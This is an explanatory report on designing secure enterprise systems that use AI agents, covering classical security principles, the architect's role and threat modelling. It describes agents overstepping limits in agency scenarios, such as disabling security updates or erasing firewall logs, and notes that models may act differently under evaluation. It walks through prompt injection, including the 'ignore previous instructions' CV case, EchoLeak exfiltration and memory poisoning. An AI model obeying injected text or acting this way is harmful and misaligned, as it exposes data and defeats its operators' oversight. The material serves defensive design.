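# Security architecture for enterprise systems that use AI agents

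## What is security architecture, and how does an AI agent differ from other software?

Security architecture is the part of system design that determines how a computer system is divided into components, what each component may do, and how far the components trust one another. For example, a company's security architecture determines whether the payroll database shares a network with the public website, and which programs may write to the database. The security architect is responsible for ensuring that a system's design meets its security requirements.

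Organisations have begun to add AI agents to their systems. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, in several steps, towards a goal. An agent might read incoming mail, look up a customer and change the customer's record without any human input between steps. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom report in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

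### What makes a decision architectural

As defined in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *security architecture* covers the division of a system into security domains, the placement of the elements that enforce policy within and between those domains, and the trust relationships among those elements. A broader definition in the same entry also covers staff and organisational units, and how all of these parts serve the organisation's mission.

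These decisions are all hard to reverse. A programmer can correct a faulty line in an afternoon, but removing an administrator account that forty applications share to log in to a database means changing all forty. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report for the US Air Force, concluded that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit if its designers did not build security in from the start. The panel's example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to examine completely. The panel saw no way to make up for such a design with local patches.

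Architecture is therefore different from finding bugs, which are places where code departs from what its designers intended. It also differs from testing. The Air Force had "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break into systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson doubted their value as proof, because the result depends on who is on the team, and a failed break-in would leave it unknown whether the system was secure. Monitoring begins once the system is running. It can reveal a theft without preventing it, and an intruder may be able to hide the evidence. An organisation needs all of these activities, and the architecture determines how much harm results from whatever the testers and monitors miss.

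### The classical ideas

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the organisation trusts to different degrees, such as where text from a public web form enters an order database. *Least privilege* is the rule that each part gets only the access its task needs. A calendar assistant breaks this rule if it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. *Defence in depth* means using several protections so that no single failure is enough for an attacker to succeed. For example, a bank may require a password to log in and also cap the size of a transfer.

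Much later work builds on Anderson's idea of the *reference monitor*, a checkpoint that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The checking mechanism must be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

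Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected eight design principles that architects still use. Some of the everyday examples below come from that paper.

| Principle | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protective parts small and simple | Reviewers can read a short permission check line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | A new employee can open no files until someone grants access |
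| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | A file server checks a user's rights at each opening, not only at login |
| Open design | Depend on secret keys, never on a secret design | A lock maker can publish its drawings, since a thief still needs the key |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | A safe-deposit box opens only with the bank's key and the customer's |
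| Least privilege | Grant the minimum the job needs | Military staff see secrets only on a "need-to-know" basis |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little machinery between users as possible | Two departments keep separate temporary storage, so neither can read the other's leftovers |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the safe way the easy way | Staff who can get access quickly have less reason to share passwords |

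The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. If a mechanism grants access explicitly, an error usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains. An error in a mechanism that lists what to forbid lets someone in, and nobody notices in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder presented the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look. According to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012), separation of privilege and least privilege became staples of the profession, while simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". The latter two matter a good deal for agents.

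A *confused deputy* is a program that a caller tricks into using authority the caller lacks. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare wanted its compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) to record usage statistics, so staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

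The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the compiler received the extra permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its own permission, and no way to state which one it was using for a given request. Tymshare first added a command to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user passes the compiler a token for the output file, so a user without a token for the billing file cannot direct output there.

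Older corporate networks had a strong outer wall, and anyone inside it could reach a great deal. *Zero trust* instead assumes that an attacker is already inside, so being on the network is not enough for a request to be trusted. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the NIST publication on the subject (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a *policy decision point* decides whether a particular user, program and device may reach a particular resource, and a *policy enforcement point* allows or blocks the connection. The publication compares the zone inside the checkpoint to an airport boarding area, where everyone has cleared security and is trusted. Zero trust shrinks that zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource. It does not always require a new check for each action. The publication describes access by session and allows that the evaluation may have happened "sometime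 recently", which matters more when the session's user is an agent that makes dozens of requests a minute.

Enterprise frameworks tie security controls to business purposes. In SABSA (Sherwood Applied Business Security Architecture), architects begin with business requirements and work down through successive layers to individual products, recording what each layer derives from. A reviewer can then trace a control, such as a limit on refunds, back to the business need it serves, and spot any need that no control meets.

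### One request, followed through an agent

Suppose a customer service employee writes to an agent, "Ms Okafor has moved. Please update her address from the email she sent this morning."

The message first reaches the *orchestration*, the ordinary program code around the model. This code identifies the employee and assembles the *context*, all the text the model will receive at this step. The context contains the developer's *instructions* (what the agent is for and what it must not do), the employee's message, descriptions of the available *tools*, and perhaps notes from the agent's *memory*, a store that persists between conversations. From this text, the *model* produces more text, in this case a *tool call* to search the mailbox for today's mail from Ms Okafor. A tool call is a request to run a function, query a system or change something outside the model.

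The model cannot search a mailbox, so the orchestration runs the search and presents a *credential*, a secret key or token that identifies the agent to the mail system. The orchestration then adds the text of the email to the context. On its next turn, the model produces another tool call to write a new address into the customer database. The database checks the agent's token, finds it valid and changes the record. The orchestration reports success to the model, which writes a confirmation, and the application displays it to the employee.

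*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, separates retrieval tools, which bring information in, from execution tools, which change something. The mailbox search is a retrieval tool, and the database update is an execution tool. The two kinds carry different dangers, because retrieval lets strangers' text into the context, while execution lets the model's output affect the world. Larger agents may also divide the work between a planner model, which breaks the task into steps, and an actor model, which carries them out.

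Each stage has its own weak point, and *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) covers them in roughly this order. On input, the agent has to distinguish the employee's commands from the contents of the mail. At the tool call, the agent acts on its plan, even a bad one, so what the credentials permit matters most there. A malicious sentence that the agent stores in memory as a "fact" may affect an unrelated task weeks later. Displaying the answer is also a risk, since a reply can contain an image link with private data in its address, and the employee's browser sends that data to an attacker's server when it loads the image.

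### Instructions and data in one channel

Ms Okafor's email entered the context as data. If it had contained a line asking for the whole customer list, that line would have reached the model in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which text that reaches a model as data is written so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. Security specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker leaves text where the system will pick it up, without accessing the system directly. In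 *direct* prompt injection, as Kim and colleagues use the term, the attacker controls part of the user's input.

Security engineers have met a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. The fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database can never execute the text. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. Developers can make attacks succeed less often by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by labelling untrusted passages. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely fix this weakness,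 and advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a *residual risk*, one that remains after controls are applied and that a named person accepts.

He argues from how the models work rather than from a measured failure rate, so it remains open how far careful training could lower that rate. Díaz and colleagues, who build these systems at Google, agree with his central point that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. This puts a trust boundary inside the context, where nothing can enforce it, so the designs that limit the damage work mostly outside the model.

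### No fixed sequence, and no fixed answer

A conventional address-update program would follow fixed steps: find the message, extract the address, and write it to the record. An architect could map that path and put a check at each boundary it crosses. In an agent, the developer fixes the tools and the loop, but the model chooses the path at run time. With five tools and ten steps, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of tool calls, which is too many to review individually even before counting what each call might contain.

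The architect has to ask instead what the agent could do with its access, whatever its purpose. David C's rule is to assume that the worst outcome of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The loop adds to the exposure because every pass can bring in more untrusted text. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates because they cause restarts.

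The same input can also lead an agent to take different actions on different runs. Most systems choose each token partly at random from the likely candidates, and a small difference early in a plan can change the steps that follow. This weakens testing, which Anderson already distrusted as proof of security. If an email containing injected instructions has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker who sends it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that models may behave differently while being evaluated, in which case even a long run of clean tests may not show how the agent behaves in service.

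### An agent with real credentials

A prompt injection that would make a chatbot produce bad text can make an agent delete files if the agent's account has permission to delete them. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which an agent is given write access to almost everything on a company's machines so that it can install software patches. An employee without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which may erase the record of the employee's earlier activity.

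This is the same problem as at Tymshare. The employee's authority and the agent's are mixed together, and the file system checks only the agent's. It is harder to fix here, because Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, which programmers could rewrite so that each request carried the right authority. A model infers from text whose instructions it is following, and an attacker can write that text. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

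Another of the agencies' scenarios shows what can happen when complete mediation is neglected. A customer-support agent receives its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on the stored approval. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and can then use the old approval to reach account functions that should have required a new check for each request. The logs record every action under a trusted name, which delays discovery.

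Sources disagree somewhat, mostly in emphasis, about how much of established security architecture still applies to agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, since agents are still software running on networks. Díaz and colleagues stress where existing methods fall short. Fixed rules are based on too little information about the situation and can make an agent useless, while the model's own judgement is too easy to manipulate, so they use both. They would also have permissions change with the task, so that an agent helping with creative writing cannot delete files during that task, even if it may do so at other times. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents to a US government request for comments on agent security widely agreed that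 the established principles still apply but need adapting. Their report summarises the opinions of people who chose to reply and does not test whether the adapted principles work.

The reference monitor probably carries over best, provided that the model is not the monitor. A model fails the tampering requirement because text it reads can change its decisions, and with billions of numerical parameters it is far too large to analyse completely. A policy enforcement point for an agent is therefore a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action according to fixed rules. In Ms Okafor's case, it could check that the employee may edit her record and that the tool call changes only the address, but it could not verify that the email really came from her.

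## What does a security architect do when an organisation builds or buys an AI agent?

An enforcement point like this exists only if a security architect includes it in the design and the people paying for the agent agree to keep it. Official job descriptions give the architect a lot of responsibility for the design but little say over whether the organisation follows it.

### The job on paper

The US government describes the security architect's job in the NICE Framework, a NIST catalogue of cybersecurity work for government, business and universities. According to *Cybersecurity Architecture*, a page kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the architect is responsible for security requirements in every aspect of an organisation's architecture, from general reference models to individual systems. The page lists fifty tasks, from configuring network routers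 to assessing effects on privacy. Five of them matter most for an agent like the one that updated Ms Okafor's address.

| Code | Task | What it could mean for the address agent |
|---|---|---|
| T1361 | Determine the impact of new systems and interfaces on the organisation's security | Find out which other systems act on a customer's address, such as the one that posts refund cheques |
| T1404 | Select security mechanisms | Decide which checks stand outside the model |
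| T1179 | Determine whether systems are consistent with architecture guidelines | Confirm that the agent logs in the way company rules require |
| T1264 | Identify gaps in the security architecture | Notice that no company rule covers software that chooses its own actions |
| T1263 | Perform security reviews | Examine the design before launch and after changes |

An agent can pass the consistency check and still be unsafe, because most companies wrote their guidelines for software with fixed behaviour. The architect therefore spends more of their time finding gaps than they would for an ordinary application. None of the fifty tasks mentions AI, and none gives the architect the power to accept a risk or stop a project.

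CISA's page reproduces version 1.0.0 of the framework, from March 2024. NIST has issued three versions since then, the latest on 28 April 2026. Its *Change Logs* do not list the architecture role among the revised roles, and the task changes in *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) do not affect any of the five tasks above. The description therefore appears to be current, apart from small corrections such as merging a duplicate entry on configuration tools.

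NIST has put its AI material in a separate "competency area" called AI Security, a cluster of knowledge and skills that people in many different jobs can learn. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements for this area, but no tasks. The previous description of the area, which CISA still displays, was about securing AI against attack, containing it and countering malicious use. The new one is about understanding AI systems and using them securely, with the most benefit and the least risk. Network Intelligence, a security company, welcomed this as a move from gatekeeping to enabling in its blog post on the 2025 draft, *Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*. The draft included knowledge of data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns) and skill in spotting errors in a model's output. However, the new description no longer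 mentions containment, which is what an architect most needs to know about when designing for an agent, though individual statements may still cover it.

The framework therefore lists what an architect should know about AI, but not which AI tasks the role involves. In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, the framework's managers said they would work with the community to add AI tasks to existing roles, but as of the April 2026 release they had not added any to the architect role.

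British descriptions put more weight on advice. In the Scottish Government's *Cyber security*, the security architect "advises and enables technical teams to make security decisions". According to *Security architects*, from the UK's Department for Education, the department's architects design, build and assure the security of systems, but they also recommend controls and inspire others to follow security principles. In Civil Service Careers' *Digital architecture*, a solution architect designs an answer to one business problem within a budget, an enterprise architect makes an organisation's technology and data work together, and a security architect looks at how things could go wrong in either kind of design.

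### One project, from the first question to the last change

Suppose Ms Okafor's supplier has not built anything yet. The head of customer service wants an agent that reads customers' emails and updates their records, and asks for the architect's opinion.

The architect should first ask whether the job needs an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to consider the full range of ways to deal with a repetitive task, including dropping it, because the alternatives may carry less risk. For example, customers could log in and change their own addresses on a web form, without an email or an agent. If customers prefer to write, a fixed program could use a model to extract the address from each email, then show it to an employee for confirmation. The model would only produce text, not choose actions.

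An agent becomes more useful when requests vary too much for a fixed sequence of steps, as when one letter covers a house move, a death in the family and a disputed bill. But the agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and handling such a letter is sensitive and not low-risk. Taken literally, their advice rules out many of the projects where agents are most attractive. An architect who goes ahead with one has to reduce the risk through the design.

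Next come the requirements. Managers tend to describe risk in business language, and the Scottish Government expects its lead architects to turn such statements into security requirements. "We can live with a few wrong addresses, but never with a leaked customer list" might become three rules:

- The agent can open only the record of the customer named in the employee's request.
- No tool returns more than one record at a time.
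- The company writes to the old address whenever an address changes.

A tester can check each of these, but nobody could sign off a requirement that "the agent must resist prompt injection", given how language models work.

The architect then draws the system, showing the components, the data that passes between them and the trust boundaries that the data crosses. An AI tool may produce the first draft, but the architect is still responsible for it. Lead architects in Scotland look for single points of vulnerability, explain how the design deals with common attacks, and mark the places that need closer technical analysis. The drawing also has to show connected systems outside the project. In this case, the refund system posts cheques to whatever address is on file, so a thief could profit from an address change, even though the task looked harmless to customer service.

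This affects the architect's decisions about whose permissions the agent uses, which component can refuse an action, and when a person must approve one. The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when human approval is necessary. Here the architect might let the agent change addresses on its own but have the refund system hold all cheques for ten days after a change. The agent has no access to the refund system, so a malicious email cannot cause it to lift the hold.

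If the arrangement works, the architect writes it up as a *pattern*, a reusable design that specifies the accounts, checks and logs. The next team that wants an agent to edit one record at a time can start from it. The Department for Education expects its architects to develop patterns for new technologies, and Scotland's principal architects contribute guidance for others to reuse. Reusing a pattern also repeats any mistakes in it, so each pattern needs an owner and a note of where it does not apply, which in this case would include agents that edit records in bulk.

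The architect then advises at the design review, where someone else usually makes the decision. The architect's work continues after launch. Scotland's principal architects monitor changes in the technical environment and judge whether to revisit earlier decisions. Such changes are common with an agent. For example, the vendor may release a new version of the model, or a team may add a tool or connect another mailbox.

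Risk can also grow while the agent stays the same. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and inherits enough access to alter contracts and approve payments. An architect can guard against this by listing in advance the changes that require a new design review, including any new system that begins to rely on the agent. The agencies also recommend starting with little access and expanding it in phases, which lets the architect plan a review at each step.

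### Building and buying

Companies that build an agent usually rent a model from an AI developer rather than train one. They write the orchestration, tools and checks around it, so the architect can shape almost everything except the model. When a company buys a finished agent, the vendor controls the orchestration as well, and the architect decides only which systems the agent can reach, which account it uses, which features are on and where its logs go.

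For the address agent, a builder can write a tool that changes only the address field. A bought product may come with a general tool for updating records. The architect could still restrict the product's database account to writing only to the address column, or put a gateway in front of the database that rejects any other change. If the product needs administrator rights to run, the remaining option is not to buy it.

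A buyer therefore has the most influence before signing the contract. Two NICE tasks apply at this stage. The architect defines security architecture requirements for acquisitions (T1168) and advises on the security requirements in a statement of work, the document that sets out what a supplier must deliver (T1293). For an agent, the architect might ask for a log of every tool call, a way to switch off individual tools, permission to run attack tests, and notice before the vendor changes the model. Notice is important because the agencies want organisations to approve specific versions of each tool, and a vendor that hosts its own product can replace a version overnight. The agencies also point buyers to guidance on the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. NIST's April 2026 release adds a role in cybersecurity supply chain risk management, and someone in that role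 can help the architect with this work.

The agencies give separate advice to developers, vendors and operators, and suggest that buyers use the advice for developers when choosing a product. They also say organisations should include only components that the owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. This rule is difficult for anyone to follow, because nobody fully understands a large language model, whether rented or bought. An owner can, however, understand what the agent's accounts allow it to do, which is another reason for the architect to concentrate on access.

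### Who decides what

The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, but do not say who should hold them. The British and American role descriptions do not divide up the decisions either. The table gives one workable division, based on what each person knows and stands to gain.

| Person or group | Decides | Leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
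| Product owner, who is responsible for what the agent does for the business | Which tasks the agent should take on | How much access those tasks justify |
| Security architect | How to divide the system, and which checks stand outside the model | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |
| Model engineers, who select and configure the model | Which model, instructions and filters to use | Which credentials the agent holds |
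| Red team, testers who attack the system with permission | Which attacks to try and what to report | Whether a finding delays the launch |
| Security chief | Company-wide security rules and exceptions to them | Whether the business needs the agent |
| Accountable executive | Whether to accept the residual risk, in writing | How severe the red team's findings are |

The product owner benefits from an early launch and the architect loses nothing from a late one, so neither is well placed to weigh the risk against the benefit alone. The executive is accountable for both. Disputes are most likely over changes that look like ordinary product work. For example, the product owner may want to let the address agent issue refunds as a new feature, and the architect may object that a stranger could then use an email to take the company's money. A sensible rule is that the product owner and the architect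 must both agree to any new tool.

### Responsibility without the power to refuse

Under the UK Government's *Secure System Architecture and Design Principal*, a senior architect may hold "accountability and responsibility" for putting secure design into practice, but can only "influence" key organisational and architectural decisions. In the equivalent profile for health and care, FEDIP's *Principal security architect*, the architect can "make and influence" such decisions, and the authority to make them could matter a good deal when a project is running late.

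Suppose the product owner has promised the address agent by the end of the month. Giving the agent access to every customer record is quicker than building a check for each request, but the architect objects. If the architect can neither refuse the design nor refer the decision to an executive, the objection is recorded and the launch goes ahead without any executive having accepted the risk. If the customer list leaks, the architect has to answer for a design he or she opposed.

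The next project may go worse, because the architect now has a reason to give vague advice, or to object to everything so that some objection is always on file. The product team also has a reason to consult the architect late or not at all. In the agencies' invented scenario, the procurement agent received broad access because the organisation wanted "to reduce friction", which is how such decisions usually look at the time. Neither the scenario nor this argument from incentives shows how often this happens.

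An architect who has a full veto and faces no consequences for using it will probably block too many projects, and departments will start buying agents without telling anyone. The Scottish Government asks its architects for proportionate controls that enable business outcomes, which is hard to do if they habitually refuse projects. A narrower power seems better, where an unresolved objection stops the launch until the accountable executive either signs to accept the risk or orders a change. The executive may still overrule the architect, but has to hear the objection first. The signature should expire after a fixed period or when the system changes, because the real risk will eventually differ from the one the executive accepted.

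### Is AI security a separate discipline?

People disagree about who should do this work. ASD's ACSC and its partners want existing security frameworks to cover agents and reject the idea of a standalone discipline. They argue that the distinction between AI and non-AI risks is disappearing as AI spreads through business processes, and that a single framework keeps governance consistent. Their own list of prerequisites for deploying agents supports this view, because an architect with no experience of language models would recognise nearly all of it, including strong authentication, credentials that expire when a job ends, encryption, and rehearsed incident plans.

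Other institutions have taken the same approach. NIST arranged its draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) around the outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework, and is preparing control overlays that adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The professional body ISC2 (2026) has mapped AI topics to all nine of its certification exams.

The agencies' own guidance provides some of the best support for the opposing case. The agencies concede that security tools for agents have gaps, that the standards are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. They also say that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Few architects have studied the statistics and machine learning needed to estimate how often injected instructions succeed, or whether a new model is easier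 to mislead than the old one.

The US Defense Department already has separate jobs for such work. DoD Cyber Exchange lists an *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, whose work includes testing AI tools against adversarial attacks in realistic operating conditions, and an *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*, whose work includes identifying AI security risks and requirements. The Social Cyber Institute's *AI Impacts on Cyber Security Workforces in the US, UK and Australia* (2026), a draft discussion paper, argues that areas such as generative and agentic AI need distinct security skills. It also reports that the number of UK-based firms offering security for AI systems rose from 66 in early 2025 to 111 by 2026. This growth is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of a new discipline, because existing security firms can add AI to their services. Both sides also have something to sell, since the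 paper's sponsors represent educators who would teach the new skills and ISC2 sells the certifications that would incorporate them.

The agencies' scenarios suggest that a competent generalist would find the main faults in these agents. The procurement agent had too much access, nobody rechecked its permissions, and other systems trusted it without reason. The support agent relied on a stored approval, and the patching agent could delete firewall logs. A specialist who made the models harder to mislead but left their access unchanged would have done less good.

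Specialists are more useful where a design depends on how the model behaves. If a vendor says its new model resists 99% of injected instructions, a generalist may treat the remaining 1% as a bug that a patch will fix. A specialist would ask who wrote the test attacks, and whether the testers kept adapting the attacks after the first ones failed, as a real attacker would.

Integration also has a practical weakness. It assumes that ordinary security staff will learn about AI, and if AI security is shared among all of them, it may not get done. The Social Cyber Institute reports that most cyber security professionals in the three countries use AI tools without formal training, and the architect's official task list still does not mention AI.

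The agencies are probably right about accountability, and the specialists about expertise. A separate AI security team with its own approval process could pass a well-behaved model without anyone examining its database account. It makes more sense to keep one architecture and one accountable executive, with specialists as testers and advisers. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, took a similar position in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*, asking NIST to build on established practice while recognising the risks unique to AI.

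A small company may not be able to afford specialists, but its architect can choose designs that depend less on their answers. If the address agent can change only one address at a time and refunds are held for ten days, the company loses little by misjudging how easily an email can fool the model.

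## How do architects work out what could go wrong with an agent?

An architect won't think to hold refund cheques for ten days until they notice that a thief could collect one by changing the address it is sent to. *Threat modelling* is the methodical search for such problems in a design. It produces a *threat model*, a structured account of what the organisation is protecting, who or what could harm it, how, and what the organisation will do about each threat.

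### Four questions and a drawing

Threat modelling comes down to four questions, which OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) takes from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement by practitioners. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation that publishes free security guidance.) For the agent that updates Ms Okafor's address, the answers might begin like this:

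- **What are we working on?** An agent that reads customers' emails and can change their addresses.
- **What can go wrong?** A stranger's email could make the agent change someone else's record.
- **What are we going to do about it?** Let the agent open only the record of the customer whom the employee named.
- **Did we do a good enough job?** Try to make the agent open a different record, and ask again whenever someone adds a tool.

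Architects usually answer the first question by drawing a *data-flow diagram*. It shows outside parties (the customer, the employee), processes (the orchestration, the model), stores (the mailbox, the customer database, the agent's memory) and arrows for the data moving between them. Dashed lines mark the trust boundaries. In *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, an online playbook for agents, the architect examines every arrow that crosses a dashed line to check whether the receiving side verifies who is calling and what that caller may do, validates the input, limits the rate of requests and logs the crossing. The architect also lists the places where the system trusts data without checking it.

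Nobody can predict an agent's path, so it is safer to draw an arrow for every transfer its credentials permit, intended or not. If the agent's mail token can send messages as well as search them, the diagram needs an arrow from the agent to the whole internet. Every tool also needs an arrow back to the model because a tool can return arbitrary instructions along with its results, as ASD's ACSC and its partners point out.

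### STRIDE, and whether it fails for agents

The best-known checklist for the second question is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example for the address agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: parties are who they claim to be | A thief writes from an account that looks like Ms Okafor's |
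| Tampering | Integrity: only authorised changes happen | Text in an email plants a false "fact" in the agent's memory |
| Repudiation | Accountability: nobody can plausibly deny an action | The log shows only the agent's account, so an employee can deny having asked for a change |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only authorised people see data | The agent's reply contains an image link that carries a customer's details to an attacker |
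| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | An email sends the agent into an endless series of searches |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: nobody exceeds their permissions | An employee who may not edit a record persuades the agent to edit it |

OWASP says STRIDE is rooted in traditional software flaws and needs expanding for AI. Schneider (2026), who reviews the architecture of AI agents, makes a more specific criticism in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, using the example of a plausible STRIDE review that examines an office assistant one component at a time. In this example, the assistant has authenticated, limited access to the mailbox. The retrieval step filters the documents it finds. Only authorised people can reach the model and its instructions, and the assistant can use only approved tools, with permission checks.

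Even if every component passes a security review, the assistant could still have a flaw like EchoLeak, which attackers could exploit in Microsoft's Copilot without a click from the victim. In such an attack, an outsider's text enters the assistant's context and changes its plan, leading it to collect private data and send it out. Nobody forges an identity or breaks a login. The harm comes from the sequence of steps, even though each component works as its designers intended.

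A defender of STRIDE could reply that the reviewer drew the system wrongly. The reviewer placed the model on the trusted side and then asked who could get at it. If the architect instead draws the model as an untrusted component, like a web browser on a stranger's computer, anything that leaves the model may be an attacker's work. The reviewer then asks what happens if an attacker chooses the database search, rather than whether the agent may search the database. The reviewer finds information disclosure at the first arrow leading from the model to the outside world. The retrieval step no longer passes either, because a filter cannot guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in whatever gets through.

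Schneider partly agrees, since he accepts that STRIDE catches such an attack when the reviewer applies it to the whole path. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how people use the method. STRIDE fails when reviewers check each component separately and place the model on the trusted side, but most of the complaint no longer applies once they place it on the untrusted side. Schneider's evidence is his own reviews and this constructed example, and he does not compare diagrams of the same agent with the model on each side.

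Even a better drawing leaves gaps. The agent's memory has to be treated as untrusted too, since it may hold a stranger's text. Reviewers can easily overlook this because the arrow from the memory starts inside the company. STRIDE also gives little help with accidental errors. If the agent misreads "Flat 12" as "Flat 21" and saves it, it makes an authorised change to the right record with the wrong content. A reviewer could stretch "tampering" to cover that, but the checklist does not prompt them to look for it. Once the model is untrusted, nearly every arrow from it raises a concern, and STRIDE offers no way to decide which concerns matter most.

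### Attack trees

An *attack tree* helps with both sequences and priorities. The root is an attacker's goal, and the branches are ways to reach it. At an OR node any one branch is enough, while at an AND node the attacker needs all of them.

Suppose a thief wants to cash another customer's refund cheque. The thief needs the address to change AND nobody to notice before the cheque goes out. The address could change because a forged email fools the employee, OR because hidden text makes the agent edit the other customer's record, OR because the thief stole an employee's password.

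If the branches are independent, the chance of success at an AND node is the product of the branches' chances. At an OR node it is one minus the chance that every branch fails, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) for three branches. With invented chances of 10% for the forged email, 5% for the hidden text and 1% for the stolen password, the thief gets the address changed about 15% of the time. A perfect defence against hidden text would reduce this to about 11%. If the company instead writes to the old address after each change, and the real customer raises the alarm four times out of five, the thief succeeds about 3% of the time.

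The letter does better because it sits at the AND node, which every route must pass through. The numbers are useful only for comparing controls, since real attackers retry and the branches may not be independent. The comparison also applies only to this goal. A letter to the old address does nothing to stop someone from stealing the customer list. The limit on which records the agent can open matters far more for preventing that theft.

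Schneider draws attack trees only for the most dangerous scenarios. He first traces each attack through five zones: the agent's inputs, its planning, its tools, its memory and its messages to other agents. After choosing controls, he asks what happens if an attacker bypasses each one, someone misconfigures it, or the attacker knows about it and adapts. In the refund example, these questions would raise the possibility that the thief steals the letter from the old address.

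### Lists and layers made for agents

A tree cannot contain a goal that nobody thought of, so architects also use catalogues of known threats. OWASP's list contains seventeen, numbered T1 to T17, each with a description and suggested countermeasures. Six questions narrow it down:

1. Does the agent decide its own steps?
2. Does it rely on stored memory?
3. Does it act through tools?
4. Does it depend on authentication?
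5. Does it need people to do its job?
6. Does it work with other agents?

Architects of an address agent that has no memory and works with no other agents can skip five of the threats, including memory poisoning, and concentrate on the other twelve. Most of the attack scenarios in the document are invented, which is reasonable for prompting ideas, but they give little evidence of how often each attack happens.

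OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications is a shorter list for setting priorities. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 contributors helped develop it. The announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, names an incident for six of the ten entries.

| Code | Risk | In plain words | Incident named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Someone else's text redirects the agent | EchoLeak |
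| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its job | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A component from outside is poisoned | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Text leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information changes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
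| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages mislead other agents | None |
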